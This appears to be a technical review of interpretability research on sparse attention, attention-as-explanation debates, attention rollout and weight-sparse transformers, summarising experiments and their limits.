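Training adjusts the model to lower this expression and adjusts λ to raise it. λ grows when predictions are worse than the target, giving prediction more weight, and shrinks when they are better, giving the edge penalty more weight. The GPT-2 run used a step size of 0.1 for λ, so with plain gradient steps, a cross-entropy of 3.60 would raise λ by 0.01 per step and one of 3.45 would lower it by 0.005. A higher λ here puts less pressure on attention, whereas in the block penalties it puts more.

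In the run with OLMo-7B, an openly released model from the Allen Institute for AI, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps. The penalty on attention connections automatically weakened until the model recovered, then slowly strengthened again.

Draye and colleagues also added a distillation term that penalises differences between the sparse model's predictions and the original model's. This made training more stable. But the term compares only predictions, so the sparse model can produce the same predictions with different attention.

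SPARTAN's penalty counts both the edges in each layer and the indirect paths that carry information between tokens over several layers. The language-model version by Draye and colleagues counts only the edges, so it limits what a token can receive in one layer more strictly than it limits the number of tokens that influence a prediction.

### How many edges remain

Retraining took seven days for GPT-2 and fourteen for OLMo, each on a single processor. Draye and colleagues don't specify whether their percentages refer to the token pairs that a causal mask permits or to all pairs, so the last two rows give both possibilities:

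| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original cross-entropy | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Cross-entropy after retraining | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Edges per head | 4.6 or 9.0 | 578 or 1,153 |
| Edges per query in each head | 0.07 or 0.14 | 1.1 or 2.3 |

An average GPT-2 head therefore has about five or nine open edges in a 64-token text, depending on the count. Even on the higher count, at least 86% of its queries have no open edge and receive nothing from the head. Across all 144 heads, each token has about 10 or 20 open edges.

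No attention function whose weights add up to 1 could reach a figure this low. Entmax must keep at least one edge per query, or 64 per head, which is at least 1.6% on either count. GPT-2 gets below 1.6% only because its heads no longer have to attend to anything.

OLMo keeps twice the percentage but about 16 times as many edges per query, because its texts are eight times as long. The percentage of edges kept is therefore a poor measure of how simple a model's attention is, unless the models are compared on texts of the same length.

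The attention sink also mostly disappears. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 (counting from 0) onwards. This fits the idea that sinks absorb spare attention, since the gate, like other attention gates, gives a head another way to do nothing. However, if the weights were measured after the gate, softmax could still be giving the first token a large weight that the gate then blocks. Such a hidden sink would weaken the head's other edges without adding to the edge count.

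### The cost in performance

Draye and colleagues say that the method does not sacrifice performance, though perplexity rose slightly, by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on a range of benchmarks.

The comparison may understate the harm. The sparse GPT-2 got 1.2 million additional training steps on texts of exactly the length used in the test, while the original model, whose loss was 3.48, had no such training. If a dense GPT-2 had trained for just as long, its loss might have fallen below 3.48, making the sparse model look worse by comparison.

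A preliminary experiment with Llama 3.2 1B avoids this problem. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version on 5 billion tokens with a context of 8,192 tokens, then tested both on finding a single item hidden in a long text. The dense model scored 91.8% and 92.5% on two tests, and the sparse model, which kept about 0.4% of its edges, scored 91.9% and 92.2%. At full length, that would be an average of 16 or 33 edges per query in each head, far more than in GPT-2. Finding one item needs few connections, so these tests would not show whether the sparse model is worse at combining information from many places.

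This form of sparse attention doesn't reduce the computation needed to run a model either. The model still has to compute every score before it can close any gates, and the gates add some computation.

### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues removed edges to make models easier to interpret, and tested whether this worked by comparing the size of circuits. They gave each model pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes an event that lasted "from the year 1363 to 13" and should continue with a number from 64 to 99. The altered prompt changes the first year to 1301, so many more endings are possible. In other prompts, the model had to identify which of two people receives an object or, for OLMo, which argument comes next in a function's documentation.

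They replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output on the altered prompt, and ranked the components by how much this changed the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They fixed the outputs of all other components either at zero or at their averages, and reported the smaller of the two resulting circuits.

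Circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Part of the reduction in edges is automatic because the sparse models have fewer edges to begin with. In a 64-token text, the dense GPT-2 has about 300,000 edges, while the sparse one has at most about 1,300. The reduction in heads is more informative because the sparse model can still use every head.

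On a task of copying a repeated sequence, the heads that remained in the sparse circuit had the pattern of induction heads, with each token attending to an earlier one at a fixed distance. The dense model needed many more heads for the same task. OLMo gave a similar result on a longer sequence.

The clearest patterns come from a much smaller experiment. Draye and colleagues trained models with four layers and one head per layer to add two-digit numbers. Without a penalty on edges, the model spread information about every digit over all positions. When the penalty was applied from the start of training, each digit of the answer attended in the first layer to the two digits it depended on, and in the second layer to the carried digit, but only when there was one. Two-digit addition has a short, known solution, which favours the penalty, so we can't assume it would work as well on ordinary text.

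### Following features through attention

Circuits made of attention heads show where a computation happens but not what information it uses, so Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2. A transcoder approximates the model's feed-forward layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe a feature from the texts that activate it. An attribution graph then connects the features that influence one another in producing a particular prediction.

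A feature at one token can influence a feature at another only through attention. In a dense model, dozens of heads may contribute to one such connection, so it's difficult to tell which heads matter or why they attend where they do.

For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', Draye and colleagues cut the sparse GPT-2's graph from 459 features to 82 by removing the less important ones. Most of these 82 fell into four groups, related to opposites, size, quotation marks and the final answer. Only a few heads carried much information from "large" to the last quotation mark, where the model has to predict "small". These heads attended almost exclusively to "large". In one of them, head 6 of layer 8, the features that drew attention to "large" were related to size and opposition.

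Draye and colleagues conclude from this that the heads route the idea of "large" to the end of the sentence and turn it into its opposite. The explanation is plausible and detailed enough to test by changing the features involved. But it covers only one prompt, and the transcoder's features do not reproduce everything the model computes.

### A simpler explanation or a different model?

If the sparse model works like the original with the useless connections removed, its circuits explain the original too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* leans towards this view, describing the removed attention patterns as possibly "redundant noise". Draye is one of its many co-authors, so the survey isn't an independent assessment.

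The comparison between the two versions of GPT-2 suggests the opposite. On the two tasks about years and recipients, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both. Two random sets of ten heads from the 144 would overlap by about 7% on average, so the sparse model clearly kept something from the original. But only 5% to 10% of its open edges matched the highest weights in the same head of the original, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random.

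Attention sinks may explain some of this low figure. Many heads in the original GPT-2 give their highest weights to the first token, and the sparse model has removed most of those connections. A head that kept its useful connections and lost only its sink would still appear to have changed almost completely. Leaving out the first token, or weighting each connection by the length of the vector it carries, would make the comparison fairer.

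Draye and colleagues accept that the circuits differ and don't regard this as a failure, because they aim to reorganise the computation into a simpler form, not to preserve it. The sparse circuits are enough for someone who intends to use the sparse model, since they describe that model. But someone who wants to understand GPT-2 as released can treat them only as a hypothesis about how it might work.

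It also weakens the paper's claim that much of the attention in ordinary models is redundant. The experiment shows that another model with far fewer edges can predict almost as well. Redundancy would mean that the original model could lose those edges without retraining, which is a much stronger claim.

Draye and colleagues ask whether a penalty applied from the start of pre-training would lead to the same circuits, and the question remains open. *Self-Ablating Transformers* offers a limited comparison. It trained small models on simple stories and allowed only the most active neurons and attention units to take part in each computation. The resulting circuits were more localised, but the restriction applies to whole units rather than single edges.

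### Few edges, but not necessarily nearby ones

The penalty is the same for an edge to the previous token as for an edge to a token 60 positions back, so the low edge count doesn't show that the remaining attention is nearby. A complete previous-token head uses 63 edges in a 64-token text, so all of GPT-2's remaining edges would be enough for only about 10 or 20 such heads, with none left for the others. The penalty may even discourage this kind of nearby attention, because a head that attends to the previous token at every position uses more edges than one that attends to a distant word only when needed.

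The published examples contain both kinds. Some heads in the sparse GPT-2 keep diagonal patterns, attending at a constant distance from the query, and the induction heads in the copy task attend to the earlier copy of the sequence. Measuring how localised the sparse model is overall would also require deciding how to treat queries with no attention weights. Attention entropy and attention distance are both defined for weights that add up to 1, and in an average head of the sparse GPT-2, most queries have no weights left.

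## Does localised attention make a model easier to interpret?

Concentrated attention makes attention maps, the grids that show each query's weights, easier to read, but there is much less evidence that it makes them a better guide to how the model works. One study correctly predicted a language model's mistakes from its internal structure, but that model had sparse weights, and the head central to the explanation spread its attention almost evenly.

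### Three claims and their tests

Suppose a model judges a film review to be negative, and its attention map shows a weight of 0.9 on the word "waste". The map is easy to read. It describes the computation faithfully only if the prediction really depends on that word. It supports predictions only if a researcher can use it to work out in advance what the model will do with a changed review. Each claim needs its own test:

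| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Readability: people can easily see what the map shows | Show people maps and ask them questions with known answers |
| Faithfulness: large weights mark what the prediction depends on | Remove tokens or change the attention, and measure the effect on the prediction |
| Prediction: the map or circuit reveals what a change will do | Write down the expected effect of a new input or an edit, then run the full model |

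To show that localised attention makes a model easier to interpret, a study also has to compare that model with one that has diffuse attention and predicts about equally well. A weaker model may be easier to explain only because it does less.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested faithfulness in recurrent networks on tasks including text classification and question answering. These networks read a text word by word, in both directions, and produce a vector for each word that can also contain information about its neighbours. A single attention step then averages the vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the average.

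One experiment compared the attention on each word with two other measures of its importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the leave-one-out measure is the change in the prediction when the word is missing. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = share of word pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

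A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, they also tested a simple model that processes each word separately before the attention step. Where a task has two classes, the table gives the results for one of them:

| Task | Recurrent model, gradient | Recurrent model, leave-one-out | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
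| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Business or world news | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention agreed with the gradient much better when each vector contained only its own word, so Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's mixing of words caused the disagreement. They acknowledged that many irrelevant words could lower τ even if the measures agree on the few that matter. But the gradient and leave-one-out rankings usually agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, so noise from irrelevant words is unlikely to be the only cause.

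The other experiments changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. An alternative set of weights emphasised "was" and gave the same probability. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

Different attention weights that give the same output are easy to find because a weighted average loses so much information. If three tokens have values of 2, 1 and −1, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so does putting all the attention on the second token.

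Jain and Wallace also checked whether concentrated attention was harder to replace, and found that it was, but only slightly. In every data set, there were cases where a word had a large weight, yet a very different attention distribution gave nearly the same prediction. An exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the model detected the disease, changing its attention usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

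### Stronger controls

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights didn't come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each text, which made it easy to find ones that left the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

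"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the tasks need attention at all. A model trained to tell business news from world news scored 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned attention on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Shuffling the weights in such a model is weak evidence about whether attention explains its predictions, because its performance hardly depends on them.

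"Attention is not not Explanation" measures how much attention varies by chance, using eight models trained from different random starting points. The models' attention was similar when they classified the sentiment of sentences, but it varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes. A large difference between two attention maps is therefore less surprising for those records.

They then trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while attending differently:

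loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A higher λ pushes the adversary's attention further from the original model's. The distance between the two, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed 0.69. On film reviews, an adversary at an average distance of 0.41 had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. Near the maximum distance, F1 fell only to 0.888. On the diabetes task, the same distance lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.645.

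In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. The figures are F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia type | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
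| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contained real information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were usually a poor guide. On film reviews, though, the adversary scored 0.905 with its own recurrent network. It could probably do this while attending to uninformative words because their vectors contained information from the rest of the review. An accurate model's attention map can therefore highlight the wrong words.

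Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. In their experiments, models trained in the ordinary way often attend to useful words. They also confirm that other attention patterns can support the same predictions, so an attention map alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Later replies

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why researchers should use attention to measure the importance of input words when saliency methods, such as gradients, exist for that purpose. This argument doesn't apply to using attention maps to study how a model moves information between positions.

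The outcome of the dispute also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method failed to produce alternative attention weights for either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be harder to replace in these tasks, or the adversary may have been harder to train.

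The training objective can change how much a prediction depends on attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tested recurrent classifiers with an added masked-token objective, which encourages the vector at each position to keep information about its own word. In one setting on newsgroup posts, replacing the learned attention with equal weights lowered the score by 9.8 points for the ordinary model and by 76.3 points for the model with the added objective. On news articles, the drops were only 2.3 and 1.5 points. Adversarial attention was also harder to find with the added objective, apart from one outlier on the diabetes data.

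Researchers need to test readability with people. Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, considering only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* that attention can't serve as an explanation. However, trust is a questionable measure of understanding, because a good explanation of a bad model should reduce people's trust in it.

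### Local attention and distant information

Transformers also mix information between words in every layer. In the earlier example of twelve layers with a five-token window, every attention map would look strictly local, but the final prediction could depend on a word 48 positions back.

Attention rollout, the starting point for Liang and colleagues' comparison of models, tries to trace these paths. In the version that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, each layer's average attention matrix Aₗ and the identity matrix I, which represents the skip connection, count equally:

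R = Ã₁₂ · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁, where Ãₗ = (Aₗ + I) / 2

Each row of R gives the estimated share of every original token in one final vector. Suppose all twelve layers spread their attention evenly over the five-token window, and the query is far from the start of the text. Rollout then attributes only about 5% of the final vector to the five tokens in the last layer's window. Weighted by their estimated shares, the original tokens are on average 12 positions before the query.

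Rollout is an estimate that can be far off. If every layer of a 12-layer model attended solely to the token four positions back, rollout would give the token 48 positions back a share of 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, because it assigns half of each layer to the skip connection. Yet a trained model could pass a signal, such as whether a quotation is still open, along this path at full strength.

Attention rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers and the value vectors, even though a small value vector can make a large attention weight unimportant. Its numbers are never negative, so it can't represent two heads that cancel each other's contributions. It misses tokens that influence where a head attends without passing on any content. A rollout map therefore needs the same faithfulness tests as an ordinary attention map.

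### Does sparse attention help?

In *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues examined models for three text classification tasks, using attention functions that can set weights to exactly zero. They found only a weak relationship between an input word and the internal vector at its position, whether attention was sparse or ordinary. They also found no other way to identify a small set of influential words from the few attended vectors. They concluded that sparsity may even make attention less suitable as an explanation.

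An attention map is simplest when one vector receives all the attention, but that vector may contain information from the whole text. Sparsity reduces the number of vectors the model combines in that step, but it doesn't separate the information already mixed within each vector.

This result counts against the claim that sparse attention is more faithful to the input words. The experiment didn't test whether people find the maps easier to read, or whether researchers can use them to predict the effect of an intervention. Like most experiments in the dispute, it used small classifiers, not large models trained to predict text.

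Draye and colleagues found small circuits after making attention edges sparse, but a head can be a clear step in such a circuit even if the vectors it moves contain mixed information. To explain a prediction fully, researchers still have to find out what those vectors contain, for example with transcoders.

### One task, many attention patterns

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied a task whose correct algorithm is known. Transformers were trained on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to identify which open bracket is still unmatched. The solution easiest to interpret would be a head that attends to that bracket, and earlier studies had found such heads.

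Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention. After "[()", the next closing bracket has to be "]". If the first layer identifies each bracket's type and depth, an opening bracket can have a value of +1 in a direction reserved for that type and depth, and its matching closing bracket can have −1 in the same direction. The values of the two round brackets then cancel, leaving only the value of the square one. Equal attention makes this value smaller but doesn't change its direction, so later steps can still use it to predict "]".

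More generally, they proved that perfect prediction at every length requires matched brackets to cancel in this way, provided that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth and every bracket contributes something to the output. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a text. If each pair left a small trace, the traces would eventually outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open. The cancellation requirement rules out very little, since many attention patterns satisfy it.

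Ordinary training also produced many attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. They compared attention maps by adding up the squared differences between corresponding weights. Across 40 random starting points, the average difference on one 16-bracket text was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random attention maps. Models with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

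Two results limit how far this generalises. When Wen and colleagues supplied each bracket's type and depth directly in one particular form, the average difference fell to 0.24, so a constrained design can lead training to nearly the same pattern each time. The ordinary models also did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, which suggests they hadn't learned the full algorithm, so some of the variety may come from different imperfect solutions.

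Accuracy on long sequences improved when training penalised the model for changing its predictions if a complete set of matched brackets came before the text. This penalty trained the property that the algorithm needs, without requiring attention to be concentrated or to fall on nearby tokens.

Readable patterns can also mislead. In another test, transformers had to copy their input, and some heads clearly attended to closing brackets. That pattern was unrelated to copying, which the models could do through their skip connections. Someone who saw only the attention maps might have concluded that the models were parsing the brackets.

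The study therefore gives a reason not to infer a model's algorithm from a readable attention map. Wen and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out understanding a particular model by examining its attention, values and later layers together.

Wen and colleagues compare two findings from 2019 about whether readable heads are the important ones. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually wasn't readable. Voita and colleagues removed heads while continuing to train the model, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Voita's method let the remaining heads adapt. If so, training with a sparsity penalty can produce readable heads that are important in the new model, even though the original model worked differently.

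### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the model's weights sparse instead of its attention. Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information in a particular text. A weight-sparse model can still attend to every token, but its sparsity limits which neurons and channels (individual numbers inside the model) can affect one another, whatever the text.

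Researchers at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations, the values the model computes for a given text.

To compare circuits, they used 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They removed as many neurons and channels as possible by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the task loss at a chosen target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. At the same pre-training loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as a dense model's.

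An edge here is a non-zero weight, not a connection between tokens. The method removes neurons and channels, then counts every non-zero weight between those that remain, so a sparse model's circuits have fewer edges partly because the model has fewer non-zero weights. Between 20 channels and 20 neurons, a dense model has 400 edges, while a sparse model may have only a few. The removal tests are stronger evidence of faithfulness than the edge counts. The small circuits were enough to perform the tasks, and removing them from an otherwise intact model severely harmed performance.

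The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Even an accurate attention map could look the same for both kinds of string, because it shows where the head attends but not the value it copies, which determines the closing mark.

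### Predicting a mistake from diffuse attention

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing square bracket or two. One head has almost constant attention scores, so it averages over all the preceding tokens. Its value is high at every opening bracket, so the average indicates how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares this average with a threshold, using an attention sink as the alternative target for its attention.

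This mechanism led Gao and colleagues to expect the model to fail on long nested lists. Suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1 and every other token 0. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one bracket gives 0.1. With a threshold of 0.15, the model can tell them apart. But two brackets among 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one.

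The full model made this mistake, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. In both cases, they used the circuit to predict that the model would fail on new inputs. The head that made these predictions possible has diffuse attention, so localised attention isn't necessary for a useful explanation.

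Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. They may use the same averaging mechanism, but the shared failure is only indirect evidence of this.

Gao and colleagues have shown success on only three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity and interpreted by hand in about a day each. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect such a circuit to be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

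### What each kind of sparsity costs

Sparse weights are much more expensive than sparse attention. The table compares the main results, but the reductions in edges are not comparable because the two studies count different things:

| | Sparse attention edges (Draye and colleagues) | Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller circuits | up to 4 times fewer heads and 100 times fewer edges | about 16 times fewer edges |
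| Main cost | perplexity 2% to 5% higher | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power for the same ability |
| Readability | clear examples, no tests with people | clear examples, no tests with people |
| Faithfulness | small circuits preserve most of the preference for the right answer | small circuits are enough for the tasks, and removing them does severe harm |
| Prediction | a testable account of one prompt | correct predictions of mistakes for one circuit |

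Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think models trained with their method are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike in the dense models it tested. However, Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers with different functions can share any single weight matrix. A correct explanation of one weight may therefore not determine the model's overall behaviour.

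Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate between its internal values and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark (') instead of a double one. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.
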